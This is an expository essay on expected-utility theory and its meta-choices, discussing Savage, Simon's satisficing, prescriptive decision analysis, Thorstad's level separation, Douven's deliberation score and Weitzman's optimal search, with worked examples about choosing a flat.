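# Heuristics and expected utility: choosing the options, the beliefs and the method of a decision

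## What an expected-utility calculation takes for granted

Expected-utility theory is the standard theory of rational choice under uncertainty in economics, statistics and philosophy. It covers choices people make before they know the outcome, such as buying insurance, planting a crop or renting a flat. The rule is to weight the value of each action's possible results by their likelihood, add them up, and take the action with the highest total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* credits the rule to Daniel Bernoulli in 1738 and its modern axioms to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944. The calculation is the same whether people use the theory to describe choices, to advise on them or to judge them.

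It needs a few terms. An *option* is a course of action that the decision maker is comparing with others. A *state* is a way the world might be that affects how an option turns out. A *probability* is a number from 0 to 1 for how likely a state is, and the probabilities of all the states add up to 1. A *utility* is a number for how good an outcome is by the decision maker's own lights. The *expected utility* (EU) of an option *a* is the average of its utilities over the states *s*, each weighted by its probability:

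$$EU(a) = \sum_{s} P(s)\,u(a,s)$$

Suppose a tenant has to choose between two flats. Flat A is far from the centre, but the city may open a tram line next to it. Flat A would be excellent with the tram (utility 80) and poor without it (30). Flat B is decent either way (55). The tenant thinks the probability that the line will open is 0.6.

| | Tram line opens (0.6) | No tram line (0.4) | Expected utility |
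|---|---|---|---|
| Flat A | 80 | 30 | 60 |
| Flat B | 55 | 55 | 55 |

For flat A the sum is 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 30 = 48 + 12 = 60. Flat B has a utility of 55 whatever happens, so under the theory A is the better choice.

The utilities represent a person's preferences among prospects, which are lists of outcomes with their probabilities. Von Neumann and Morgenstern set three conditions on these preferences. First, they must rank all prospects without going in circles. Second, for any prospect that ranks between two others, some mixture of the better and the worse must be exactly as good as the middle one. Third, a preference between two prospects must stay the same when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with the same third prospect. If the preferences meet these conditions, a utility function can represent them, so that the preferred prospect always has the higher expected utility. Only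 the relative spacing of the numbers matters, so the tenant could write 8, 3 and 5.5 and get the same recommendation.

Giving flat B a utility of 55, halfway between 30 and 80, implies that the tenant would be indifferent between getting flat B for certain and a coin toss between flat A with a tram and flat A without one. Flat A is therefore the better choice whenever the line is more likely than not to open. At a probability of 0.45, the EU of flat A falls to 52.5, so B is better.

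### The inputs

The arithmetic takes one line, but somebody had to choose all the inputs first. They decided to compare two flats rather than five, and to worry about the tram rather than the damp or the landlord's plans to sell. They also chose the probability of 0.6 and the utilities.

Somebody also had to decide to calculate expected utility rather than use another rule. Herbert Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) lists it alongside other classical rules. Under one of them, the max-min rule, the chooser assumes that the worst will happen whatever they do, and picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Flat A's worst outcome has a utility of 30 and flat B's has a utility of 55, so a chooser using this rule picks B. The flats, states and utilities are the same as before, but the max-min rule doesn't use the probability of 0.6.

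A *meta-choice* is a choice about how to decide: which options and beliefs to use, how long to think, which method to follow. The tenant makes hers alone, while an institution such as a housing association writes them into its procedures. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) explicitly allowed the "person" of his theory to be a family, a corporation or a nation. For a machine that chooses, the designer must either make the meta-choices or build the machine to make some of them itself.

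The best-known complaint concerns the options. In *Organizations* (1958), a founding text in the study of how firms and agencies decide, James March and Herbert Simon objected that the theory of rational choice treats the set of alternatives as simply "given". The decision maker starts with the options already laid out, and the theory does not explain where they came from. Simon had raised the point earlier, in a draft for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Simon (1953) put the set of alternatives first in a list of constraints that are not objects of rational calculation.

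People don't always accept the options they are given. Simon mentions in a footnote that he gave students and friends a problem about a hot-dog stand, in which the pay-off depended heavily on an event whose probability nobody could compute. They were extremely reluctant to stick to the alternatives in the problem. They disliked the one that could bring either a large profit or ruin, and tried to invent new ones that depended less on the event. The anecdote is weak evidence, but it illustrates that the expected-utility formula can rank the gamble against the other listed options but can't produce the new option these people were looking for.

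### Look before you leap

There are two ways to deal with a meta-choice. *Building in* means treating it as one more option or uncertainty inside the expected-utility calculation. *Explicit management* means settling it outside the calculation, by a separate rule, routine or review.

The statistician Leonard Savage, whose book first appeared in 1954, used an example about breakfast to show how far building in can go. A cook has five good eggs in a bowl and an unbroken sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. Breaking it into the bowl yields either a six-egg omelet or five ruined eggs. Using the saucer protects the omelet but leaves a saucer to wash. The saucer is already a case of building in, because it turns the question of whether to find out more first into an option to be weighed like the others.

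Savage then considers what the table seems to leave out. If the cook doesn't know whether one rotten egg spoils a six-egg omelet, the problem has four states instead of two, one for each combination of the egg's condition and the answer to that question. If a ruined omelet would force a further decision about what to eat, the option of breaking the egg into the bowl splits into several, such as "break it into the bowl and, in case of disaster, have toast". In this way, a chain of decisions over time becomes a single choice of a plan.

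Savage contrasted the proverb for this approach, "Look before you leap", with "You can cross that bridge when you come to it", and thought there was truth in both. Carried to its logical extreme, the first would require a person to consider every possible policy for the rest of their life, in full detail and under every state the world might be in, and to choose one policy today. Savage called this "utterly ridiculous" because nobody can do anything remotely like it, not because the person might later regret the policy. He added that even planning a picnic or playing a game of chess on this principle is beyond human power.

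The number of possible states doubles with each yes-or-no question added. If each of a dozen eggs may be good or rotten, the dozen has 2¹², or 4,096, possible states. A tenant who considers twelve yes-or-no questions about the neighbourhood also has 4,096 states to consider, and must find a utility for each flat in each state.

Savage still kept "Look before you leap" as the principle of his theory. He argued that crossing bridges when one comes to them means isolating a problem small enough that one can look before leaping within it. He called such a simplified problem a *small world*, one whose options and states a person can list in advance. In *Making decisions in large worlds*, Ken Binmore defines a world as small if one can always look before leaping, and as large if it contains bridges that nobody can cross before coming to them.

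The cook and the tenant each have to choose a small world, and Savage admitted that he couldn't formulate criteria for doing so. He believed the choice may be a matter of judgment and experience, for which nobody can state complete and sharp principles. It reassured him that people have a lot of practice at it and mostly agree, though he offered this as common experience, not as a finding. A badly chosen small world can mislead the person who relies on it. So the most thorough version of building in begins, by Savage's own account, with a step of explicit management.

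The tenant can take either approach when deciding whether to learn more about the tram. She can build the question into the calculation by adding the option "ring the transport authority before signing" and states for what the official might answer. She then needs new estimates of how reliable the official is and how much a wasted afternoon matters to her. Or she can manage the question explicitly by deciding on Monday to ask around until Friday and then choose based on what she has heard. This rule needs none of those estimates, but it also doesn't depend on how much is at stake, so she asks around for just as long when the flats are nearly equal as when one is much better.

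### Simon and the satisfactory option

Rules like that one are closely related to heuristics. A *heuristic* is a decision rule that deliberately ignores part of the available information or inference. "Take the flat nearer to work" is a heuristic because it ignores the rent, the damp and the tram. *Satisficing*, the heuristic most closely associated with Simon, means searching until an option meets a preset level of aspiration and then taking it. His 1955 article describes the idea in full but doesn't use the word, referring only to "satisfactory" pay-offs.

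Simon wanted to replace the all-knowing "economic man" of the textbooks with a chooser who has the information and computing power that real organisms have. He wrote that the classical rules require the chooser to attach a definite pay-off, or at least a definite range of pay-offs, to every possible outcome, which leaves no room for unanticipated consequences. The chooser must also be able to rank any outcome against any other and, to maximize an expected value, must have a probability for each outcome. Simon claimed there was no evidence that people perform such computations, or can perform them, in choices of any complexity. He admitted that his alternative rested on "casual empiricism" and that the unconscious mind might be a better decision maker than the conscious one.

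His proposal replaces the scale of utilities with two values, satisfactory and unsatisfactory. The chooser first identifies a set of satisfactory outcomes, then looks for an option whose possible outcomes all fall within that set. If options come up one at a time, the chooser takes the first that meets this condition.

With an aspiration level of 50, flat A fails, because it might turn out to be worth 30. Flat B passes in both states, so the tenant takes B, even though A has the higher expected utility, and she doesn't need to estimate how likely the tram is. If she raises the level to 60, neither flat passes. Simon says that the aspiration level can then drop, as it tends to when satisfactory options are hard to find, or the chooser can look for options that weren't on the list. More persistent choosers rely more on searching. This partly answers the complaint about given alternatives, because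 failure to find a good enough option prompts a search for new ones.

To see how much effort this saves, Simon tried it on two middle-game chess positions. Eight moves by each player allow about 10²⁴ legal continuations. By looking only for a line that led to a clearly won position, he cut the number he had to examine to fewer than 100. This was a rough trial by one man on two positions, but the saving is so large that it doesn't need a precise measurement. The trial measured only the saving in work, not the quality of the resulting moves.

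Simon himself raises the objection that a house seller who regards $15,000 as acceptable and anything above it as satisfactory would, if rational, still prefer $25,000 to $16,000. Part of his answer is that offers often arrive in sequence. The seller then has to accept or refuse $16,000 before finding out whether anyone will offer $25,000, and so can't choose between the two. He adds that where extra money matters less and less, classing prices only as satisfactory or unsatisfactory may be a fair approximation to a finer scale.

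This leaves open where the aspiration level comes from, and here Simon's article uses both approaches. In an appendix, Simon calculates the best acceptance price for the house. Today's price should equal what the seller can expect to get by waiting and setting the best prices from tomorrow on. Suppose one offer arrives each day, either $14,000 or $18,000 with equal chances, and the seller must sell by Sunday. On Sunday he takes whatever comes, which is worth $16,000 on average, so on Saturday he should refuse anything lower. Saturday therefore gives him an even chance of getting $18,000 and an even chance of waiting for Sunday's offer, worth $16,000 on average. His acceptance price for Friday is the average of these two amounts, $17,000.

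Here an expected-value calculation sets the aspiration level, but the seller needs virtually complete knowledge of the chances of every offer on every later day. Simon suggests that a seller who lacks this knowledge will fix a final date and a price at which he can certainly sell by then, start with a high price, and adjust it as he watches the offers, without computing probabilities.

Simon did not object to the calculation for people who could do it. If choosers knew the cost of searching and could measure it on the same scale as the pay-offs, it would make sense to speak of an optimal amount of searching. His central argument was that they generally don't know these costs. But he also granted that showing one procedure to be more rational than another usually requires a broader standard that covers both. The seller who adjusts his price by feel can't apply that standard himself, for the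 same reason that he couldn't calculate the price.

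## Deciding what the theory is being used for

The house seller who adjusts his price by feel never calculates the best acceptance price. Whether that is a problem for expected-utility theory depends on what the theory is being used for. An economist may want to predict the sale, a philosopher may want to know what a perfectly rational seller would do, and a friend may want to advise the seller. In *Descriptive, Normative, and Prescriptive Interactions in Decision Making* (1988), Bell, Raiffa and Tversky name these three uses. A *descriptive* analysis is about how people choose, a *normative* analysis is about how a fully rational person would choose, and a *prescriptive* analysis is about how real people, who worry, tire and miscalculate, can choose better. Some writers use "normative" and "prescriptive" interchangeably.

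Their main example is an experiment by McNeil and colleagues, who asked 238 patients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine they had lung cancer and choose between surgery and radiation. Of 100 people who have surgery, 90 live through the treatment, 70 are alive after a year and 38 after five years. Of 100 who have radiation, all live through the treatment, 79 are alive after a year and 26 after five years. When participants saw the figures in this form, 37 percent preferred radiation, compared with 61 percent when the same figures were given as deaths ("10 die during treatment", and so on).

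A descriptive model has to account for that gap. The usual normative theory doesn't allow for it, because both groups had the same information. A doctor advising a patient has a prescriptive problem, since any way of presenting the figures may sway the patient's answer. Presenting them both ways doesn't solve this, because participants who saw both responded much more like those who saw only the deaths. Most people who learned that they had been inconsistent were inclined to change their choices, but weren't sure which preference to change.

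Bell and colleagues then show how an adviser might use the theory to help a patient choose between surgery and radiation. Their example uses 100 balls, each marked with one fate under surgery and one under radiation. The two fates can match on 78 of the balls: 20 deaths within the first year, 32 between the first and fifth years, and 26 people alive after five. The adviser removes these balls. On the remaining 22, surgery means 10 deaths during treatment and 12 people alive after five years, while radiation means one death within the first year and 21 between the first and fifth. The adviser now makes surgery slightly worse (11 deaths during treatment and 11 people alive after five years) and radiation slightly better (all 22 die between the first and fifth years). If the patient would still prefer an even chance of dying during treatment or living at least five years to certain death between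 the first and fifth years, she should choose surgery.

Removing the matching balls relies on von Neumann and Morgenstern's third condition, that a preference between two prospects must stay the same when both are mixed with the same third prospect. But the patient may not accept this condition. She might ask whether she would find out what would have happened under the other treatment, because that would affect how she felt afterwards. Bell and colleagues think an adviser must take such a question seriously, and they warn that a clever series of comparisons can lead a client to accept a preference she doesn't really have.

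The three kinds of analysis also face different tests, and they turn the same meta-choice into different problems. Take the tenant's decision about when to stop viewing flats:

| | Descriptive | Normative | Prescriptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test of a good model | It matches observed choices | It is an acceptable ideal of rational choice | It helps people make better decisions |
| When to stop viewing flats | When do tenants stop, and what makes them lower their aspirations? | Which stopping point has the highest expected utility, once time and effort count as costs? | Which stopping rule can this tenant follow with good results? |

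Answering one of these questions doesn't necessarily answer the others. An adviser might believe that maximizing some complicated utility function would justify satisficing. Bell and colleagues suggest that if nobody can write that function down, the adviser may still do better to organise the advice around satisficing. The advice then addresses explicitly when to stop searching, a decision that the normative analysis includes in its calculation, so the two don't conflict.

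Using expected utility itself as advice takes a lot of work. Bell and colleagues call it a "Platonic myth" that people already have complete probabilities and utilities in their heads for an analyst to uncover. The client has to construct them by comparing simple hypothetical cases one by one and revising inconsistent answers. Bell and colleagues favour this method, but admit that they have no trial in which a trained group did better in life than an untrained one. They know of some favourable laboratory results but don't expect those to convince a sceptic.

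### A criterion and a procedure

A theory can provide a test for whether a choice is right (a criterion) without providing steps for reaching that choice (a procedure). An adviser can therefore accept expected utility as the criterion and still recommend satisficing as the procedure. In the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Wolfgang Schwarz argues that the principle of maximizing expected utility is only a criterion. It specifies which acts a person should choose, given their beliefs and desires, but not how to arrive at the choice.

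In fact, calculating is usually not the best option. Suppose the tenant's beliefs and utilities give flat A an expected utility of 60 and flat B 55, as before, and working this out costs her 1 in time and trouble. She can take A, take B, or calculate and then take whichever comes out ahead. The last option is worth 60 − 1 = 59, so taking A straight away is better. In general, with a calculation cost *c*:

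$$EU(\text{calculate}) = \max\{EU(A),\,EU(B)\} - c$$

This is always less than the expected utility of the better flat. Schwarz sets the same puzzle as an exercise, with a choice between turning left and turning right.

The argument assumes the tenant already knows what her beliefs imply, but a real tenant may not know which flat has the higher expected utility. If she would otherwise toss a coin between them, her expected utility is 57.5, and doing the calculation is worth the 1 unit of utility it takes.

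The criterion can also pick out an act that almost nobody could find in time. Schwarz imagines offering someone £100 to name the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. They would win by saying "181 and 457", and it follows from simpler facts they already know that these are the factors. But very few people have a procedure for working out the answer that quickly.

Schwarz argues that people can come close to maximizing expected utility without calculating it, because one option is often plainly better than the rest, and habits, plans and heuristics can guide many of their other choices. Someone who has decided to go to the shop can keep walking unless they get surprising news or their basic values change. A musician who stopped to compute the expected utility of every possible next note would probably ruin the performance. On this account, heuristics are often efficient ways of maximizing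 expected utility, so the theory supports using them.

Part of this answer depends on giving habits and plans a value of their own. Schwarz suggests, for example, that people who value obeying orders can maximize expected utility with little calculation by doing as they are told. This may make the criterion too easy to meet, because if an analyst can add a value for whatever a person habitually does, almost any conduct will count as maximizing expected utility. To show that a habit is good, the analyst has to judge it by what the person would value without the habit.

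Simon drew a related distinction in *From Substantive to Procedural Rationality* (1976). Behaviour is *substantively* rational when it suits the chooser's goals under the circumstances, and *procedurally* rational when it is "the outcome of appropriate deliberation" (quoted in Thorstad's *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, 2022). We can judge whether the seller is substantively rational from his goals and the market, but to judge whether he is procedurally rational we also need to know what he could find out and work out. A seller who watches the offers carefully and still sells a day too early fails the substantive test but may pass the procedural one.

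### Choosing "as if"

If the theory is only a criterion, an economist can use it to predict choices without claiming that anybody calculates. Milton Friedman gave the classic defence of this approach in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953). His example is an expert billiard player, who makes shots as if he knew the equations of motion and could solve them at a glance. Nobody thinks he solves them, but he wouldn't be an expert if he couldn't reach much the same result some other way. Friedman argued that economists should judge a theory by its predictions, not by whether its assumptions are realistic.

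Bell and colleagues describe how economists apply this reasoning to markets. If many people strayed far from maximizing, a few others would exploit their mistakes, and learning and adaptation would bring the economy close to the state the model predicts. The argument is weaker where mistakes carry no penalty or the chooser can't try again. A tenant may rent a flat only a few times in her life and never learn how the flat she rejected would have turned out.

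In *As-If Behavioral Economics* (2010), Nathan Berg and Gerd Gigerenzer attacked the "as if" defence, both for expected utility and for the theories meant to replace it. Their main example is *prospect theory*, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed in 1979 as a more realistic account of risky choice. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point, feel losses more strongly than gains, and give probabilities a distorted weight. Berg and Gigerenzer objected that, taken literally, this involves more computation than expected utility, because the chooser must still go through every outcome and also transform the probabilities. They also objected that a model with extra adjustable numbers will fit old data better even if it has nothing to do with how people think. They wanted tests on new data and evidence about the decision process itself.

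Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, ran a test of the first kind with 9,831 pairs of gambles, more than thirty times as many as any earlier dataset had. Participants saw the pay-offs and probabilities of both gambles in a pair and chose one. Each participant's payment depended on one gamble picked at random from those they had chosen. The researchers then trained neural networks on about 9,000 of the pairs and tested them on the remaining 1,000 or so.

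They built each theory into the structure of a network. In the expected-utility version, the network could learn any utility function *u* for the pay-offs *x*, but had to apply the standard formula with the stated probabilities *p*. The predicted chance of choosing gamble A then rises with its expected utility:

$$P(A) \propto \exp\Big(\eta \sum_i u(x_i)\,p_i\Big)$$

Here η measures how reliably people pick the gamble with the higher total. The prospect-theory version could also learn a distortion of the probabilities. An unconstrained network received all the information about both gambles and could combine it in any way. The accuracy below is the share of pairs for which the model predicted the gamble most people chose.

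| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Expected utility, learned utility function | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory, learned functions | 82.33% |
| Mixture of theories | 84.15% |
| Unconstrained network | 84.81% |

Expected utility therefore predicts the majority's choice about four times in five, and prospect theory adds less than one percentage point. Peterson and colleagues tried 21 other well-known theories, and none did better than prospect theory. Friedman's approach does quite well here for a rough forecast. But the biggest improvement came from letting the value of a gamble depend on the other gamble on offer, which expected-utility theory rules out.

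The researchers use the mixture of theories to try to make this finding understandable. The model blends two utility functions and two ways of weighting probabilities, in proportions that depend on the pair of gambles. One of the weightings leaves the probabilities undistorted, as in expected utility, and one of the utility functions makes losses count for more, as in prospect theory. When every outcome of one gamble beats every outcome of the other, the model assigns a fixed chance that a person will pick the worse gamble. A descriptive model needs to allow for such choices, but a normative model that permitted them would be defective. The participants picked the better gamble less reliably than people in earlier laboratory experiments did, so some of their choices may have been guesses.

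Peterson and colleagues found that theories written by people predicted best when data were scarce and fell behind as data grew. Later work has changed part of that picture. In *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning*, Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2025), a team that includes four of the five researchers behind the 2021 test, combined a psychological theory called BEAST with a machine-learning method. On two large datasets, the combination predicted better than neural networks trained on extensive data. According to the first version of the paper (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019), BEAST treats choice as driven mainly by expected values and the probability of regret. Unlike most classical models, it doesn't require people to understand and believe the description of the gambles.

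Simple formulas have also predicted choices well. *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026) describes a search for compact models on the 2021 data, which found a short version of prospect theory that was 82.4 percent accurate, level with the neural version. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025) takes the opposite approach with Centaur, a language model trained further on more than ten million choices from 160 experiments. The paper presents Centaur as able to predict behaviour in any experiment that can be described in words.

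None of this provides the evidence about process that Berg and Gigerenzer demand, because a model can predict a choice without reproducing the steps that led to it. The 2021 test also doesn't cover most meta-choices. Its participants were given two options, with every pay-off and probability stated, whereas the tenant has to work these out before she can compare her flats.

### The conference hotel

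Another difficulty is that a good procedure can lead to a poor choice. Thorstad imagines someone who needs a hotel room for a conference and decides to satisfice. The room must cost less than $150, be within five miles, have at least three stars and include breakfast. She passes up an excellent $100 room with a first-rate rewards programme because it is six miles away. She later books a room that barely meets her conditions, at the top of her price range.

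Satisficing allowed this because it treats $149 and $100 as equally good, ignores anything not on the list, such as the rewards programme, and doesn't let a low price make up for an extra mile. It may still be the right method for her. Suppose the room she passed up is worth 80 to her and the one she booked is worth 55. Over many trips, satisficing gets her rooms worth 70 on average, or 65 after subtracting 5 for her time and trouble. Comparing every hotel on every point would get her rooms worth 85, but only 55 after subtracting 30 for her time and trouble. She is then right to satisfice, even though it got her the worse room this time.

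Thorstad calls this the problem of *rational irrationality*. Most philosophers would rather avoid the paradox, but the economist Frank Knight accepted it in 1921, writing that "the rational thing to do is to be irrational" when deliberation is not worth the effort.

One solution is to judge the act by the procedure that produced it. If satisficing was rational, then booking the room was rational too. Thorstad calls this the way of indirection, and finds it in Simon's definition of procedural rationality and in most later work on bounded rationality.

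Another option is to weaken the standard, so that an act is rational if it is good enough. The philosopher Michael Slote defended a view of this kind in 1984. It suits small decisions, such as picking a bottle of vinegar from a crowded shelf, where finding the best one could take half an hour. But Slote applied it to a house seller who could get more money with no extra delay or risk and doesn't ask for it. Simon defended the satisficing seller on the grounds that offers arrive in sequence, but that defence doesn't help here, because this seller would lose nothing by asking for more. Thorstad can't see how turning down free money could be rational, when the seller could at least give it to charity.

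Thorstad's own answer, *level separation*, applies the full maximizing standard separately to the act and to the procedure. Booking the room was irrational because 55 is less than 80, but satisficing was rational because 65 is more than 55. The verdicts can differ because the effort of thinking affects the value of a procedure but not the value of a room. Both verdicts depend on what she could expect beforehand, so the poor room isn't just bad luck. Thorstad would assess her choice to satisfice in the same way, one level up. He hopes this approach also escapes the regress problem, the worry that deciding how to decide never ends.

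He tests the way of indirection on a well-known puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents because they read "$1.00 more than the ball" as "$1.00". But if the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents.

People who answer "10 cents" without checking may still be acting sensibly, because checking takes time. Suppose that a check takes one minute, a mistake wastes ten, and quick answers are wrong 5 percent of the time. Always checking takes one minute per problem, while never checking wastes half a minute on average. A person who sensibly skips the check will therefore sometimes give a wrong answer. Thorstad points to evidence that people take longer over the puzzle, and feel less sure of their answers, than with similar problems that contain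 no trap. This shows that they notice a risk, though not that they weigh it correctly.

If they do weigh it correctly, the way of indirection gives no grounds for criticism, because good control over their thinking led to the answer and so made it rational. That seems wrong, especially if they then bet on the answer. Weakening the standard helps little. If "10 cents" is good enough, people have no reason to take it back, yet they often withdraw such answers once they see the error. If it isn't good enough, the puzzle about good thinking and bad answers remains. Level separation gives the natural verdict that the belief and the reasoning behind it were faulty, while the decision not to check may have been sound.

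Thorstad also considers a mother who borrows too much because food, school and work take up all her attention, and whose family is then evicted. He argues that her family can blame her, so she must have acted irrationally. This is his weakest argument, since people can resent a choice that wasn't irrational. But the case shows why the level of assessment matters. Someone who would deny housing to people who lost their homes through their own irrational choices will refuse her if they assess the loan, but help her if they assess how she divided her attention.

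The best objection to level separation starts from a principle Thorstad accepts, that nobody can be rationally required to use a strategy beyond their abilities. He applies it to strategies, but the same reasoning seems to cover acts. Anyone can say "181 and 457", so by the maximizing standard a person who can't factor 82,717 in ten seconds acts irrationally by staying silent. He could reply that people choose only among options available to them as rational agents, and that naming the factors isn't one of these. The hotel guest can then say much the same about the $100 room. She could have booked it, but only a comparison she was right to skip would have told her it was better.

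So the verdict on the booking doesn't guide the guest while she is searching, but it can help her, or whoever designs a booking service, review the rule afterwards. The poor result is a reason to ask whether a low price should make up for an extra mile, and whether a rule that allows this would still be easy enough to follow. An expected-utility calculation can help answer these questions, even if the guest never makes one while choosing a room.

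## Finding the options

People can also miss good options because they never think of them, unlike the hotel guest, who saw the better room and turned it down. Douven (2002), in *Decision theory and the rationality of further deliberation*, builds a theory around a case of this kind. Someone has a free afternoon to decide how to spend the evening. He thinks of a few dull plans and immediately settles on the best one, although he has hours to come up with something better. His choice is still rational under the standard theory, which requires only that he choose the plan with the highest expected utility among those he considered.

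Like March and Simon, Douven objects that the theory takes the options as given. He thinks this leaves out features of the situation that matter a great deal to how we judge the choice. He wants to build these features into the theory while keeping it recognisably Bayesian, with the probabilities being the chooser's own degrees of belief.

### Four repairs

Douven considers four simpler repairs and rejects them all. One is to treat "Should I think further?" as a second-order decision with its own table of options and probabilities. But somebody has to supply the options for that table too, which leads to a regress.

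Another repair is to add a catch-all, "do something else", so that the list covers everything the person could do. This doesn't make the list useful, because the expected utility of "something else" depends on whether he would end up going to a concert, ringing an old friend or starting a fire. If he knew which he would do, he could list that action and wouldn't need the catch-all.

Adding "deliberate further" looks more promising because he can actually do it. It resembles using the saucer in Savage's omelet problem, except that the cook knows the egg will be either good or rotten and can decide in advance what to do in each case. Someone waiting for an idea can't list the ideas he might have and give each one a utility. He can also deliberate all afternoon and still carry out any of the evening plans, so deliberating isn't an alternative to them in the way they are alternatives to each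 other.

The remaining method is satisficing, and its results depend on the aspiration level. If the level is low, he may accept a dull plan and stop thinking at two in the afternoon. If it is high, he has to keep looking even when he has good reason to believe that no plan will meet it. Satisficing is based on whether the plan in hand is good enough, without regard to how likely he is to find a better one.

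### Scoring the case for further thought

Douven's own measure combines these two considerations. It divides the probability of finding a sufficiently better option by the expected utility of the best option so far:

$$\text{score} = \frac{P(\text{finding a sufficiently better option})}{EU(\text{best option so far})}$$

The higher the score, the stronger the case for further thought. Suppose the tenant choosing between flat A, with an expected utility of 60, and flat B, with 55, thinks she has an even chance of finding a sufficiently better flat. The score is then 0.5/60, or about 0.0083. If her best flat so far were worth only 20, it would be 0.025. She has to judge how likely she is to find a good flat, but she doesn't have to describe the ones she hasn't found. Someone who knows the local market may well be able to make that judgement.

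Douven supports the measure with axioms. Any such measure should presumably rise with the chance of finding something better and fall as the current option improves. The ratio does both, but so do many other formulas, such as the same probability divided by the square of the expected utility. Choosing the plain ratio also assumes that doubling the chance of success strengthens the case for thinking exactly as much as halving the value of the current option does, and it is hard to see why that should be so.

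The more serious difficulty is that the score depends on the scale of the utilities. Only the relative spacing of utilities has a meaning, so the tenant can stretch or shrink her scale without changing any preference. Suppose the worst outcome she can think of has a utility of 1, and she shrinks every distance from it to a tenth, so that a utility of *u* becomes 0.9 + 0.1*u*. The utility of flat A falls from 60 to 6.9 and that of flat B from 55 to 6.4, but the score rises almost ninefold, from 0.0083 to 0.072. With a threshold such as "keep thinking above 0.05", she would therefore stop on the original scale and continue on the new one.

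The tenant also can't use the scores just to work out which decision needs more thought and spend her afternoon on that one. Suppose she has an evening class to choose too. The best class she has found is worth 20, and she has a 0.2 chance of finding a sufficiently better one.

| | Original scale | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.5/60 = 0.0083 | 0.5/6.9 = 0.072 |
| Evening class | 0.2/20 = 0.0100 | 0.2/2.9 = 0.069 |

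On the original scale the class needs more thought, and on the new scale the flat does.

She could fix the scale by assigning 1 to the worst outcome she can think of and 100 to the best. But then the case for looking at more flats would depend on how good her best imaginable outcome is, even if she has no prospect of getting it. Thinking of a better one would change every score.

Douven is right that we should consider the chance of finding a better plan when judging the evening plan. A rule that does this without depending on the utility scale has to compare one difference in utility with another. Economists who study search, for example, compare the gain from looking further with the utility lost by looking.

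### A calculated aspiration level

In *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, Weitzman (1979) imagines a searcher, Pandora, who faces several closed boxes. Each contains a reward of unknown size, but she knows how likely each size is. She pays a fee for each box she opens, and she can open them in any order and stop whenever she likes. She keeps only the best reward she has found.

The solution gives each box a *reservation price*, which is the value of the best reward so far at which Pandora would be indifferent between stopping and opening just that one box. She should open the boxes in descending order of reservation price, and stop once the best reward so far exceeds the reservation price of every box still closed.

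The tenant can use this rule if she treats flats she hasn't seen as boxes. Suppose that each is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100 to her, and that the time and trouble of a viewing amount to a loss of 2. She already has flat A, worth 60. An unseen flat has a 60% chance of being worse, in which case she gains nothing, and a 40% chance of being better, by 20 on average. One more viewing therefore gains her 0.4 × 20 = 8 on average, which is more than the loss of 2, so she should view another flat.

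The better the flat she already has, the less she can expect to gain. The reservation price *z* is the point at which the average gain just covers the cost:

$$\int_z^{100}\frac{x-z}{100}\,dx = \frac{(100-z)^2}{200} = 2$$

This gives (100 − *z*)² = 400, so *z* is 80. She should keep viewing flats until she finds one worth more than 80, and then take it. With the rescaled utilities, the average gain over flat A would be 0.8 and the cost 0.2, so the advice would be the same.

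A tenant who follows this rule is satisficing, but she calculates her aspiration level from the cost of a viewing and how much the flats on the market vary. Simon calculated the best acceptance price for a house in much the same way.

The same assumptions show how much a badly chosen level would cost her. With plenty of flats to view, each level leads to the following results on average:

| Aspiration level | Viewings needed | Value of the flat she takes | Value less viewing costs |
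|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 75 | 71 |
| 70 | 3.3 | 85 | 78.3 |
| 80 | 5 | 90 | 80 |
| 90 | 10 | 95 | 75 |
| 95 | 20 | 97.5 | 57.5 |

The calculated level is the best, but a guess of 70 loses less than 2 points. In this example, a tenant could skip the calculation, pick a sensible number and do almost as well, provided she doesn't aim too high. Raising the level from 80 to 95 quadruples the number of viewings.

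Weitzman's rule also gives the order of search, which can go against common sense. Suppose a research department can develop either of two technologies, alpha and omega, for making the same product, and will use only one. Under the rule, it should start with omega, even though alpha is cheaper, quicker and safer, and has the higher average saving. Alpha costs 15 to develop, takes one period, and will save either 100 or 55, with equal chances. Omega costs 20, takes two periods, and has a 0.2 chance of saving 240 but otherwise saves nothing. With interest at 10 percent per period, alpha alone is worth 55.5 and omega alone 19.7.

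This is because a failure with omega still leaves alpha to fall back on, while a success ends the search at once. When to open a box therefore depends on the chance of a result good enough to end the search, not on the low end of the box's range. Omega's reservation price is about 58 and alpha's about 56. Starting with omega is worth 56.3 and starting with alpha is worth 55.9, so the advantage is small. For the tenant, it can make sense to view the long shot first, such as a cheap flat in a street where most are awful, as long as the decent one will still be available afterwards.

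All this depends on knowing what is in the boxes, or at least the odds. If flats in the tenant's city are really worth between 0 and 70 to her, the correct reservation price is about 53, and she should have taken flat A straight away. If she wrongly believes the range goes up to 100, she will hold out for a flat worth more than 80, which doesn't exist, and pay 2 for each flat she views.

She would probably notice. If the range did go up to 100, ten viewings in a row at 70 or below would happen less than 3 percent of the time. Weitzman's model leaves out this kind of learning, as he acknowledges. Adam (1999), in *Learning while Searching for the Best Alternative*, extends the model to a searcher who learns along the way, and finds that simple reservation prices are still optimal for a large class of learning rules. This searcher doesn't need to know the distribution at the start, but she needs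 a rule for revising her beliefs about it. Simon's chooser reacts in a similar way without needing a distribution, by lowering the aspiration level when satisfactory options prove hard to find.

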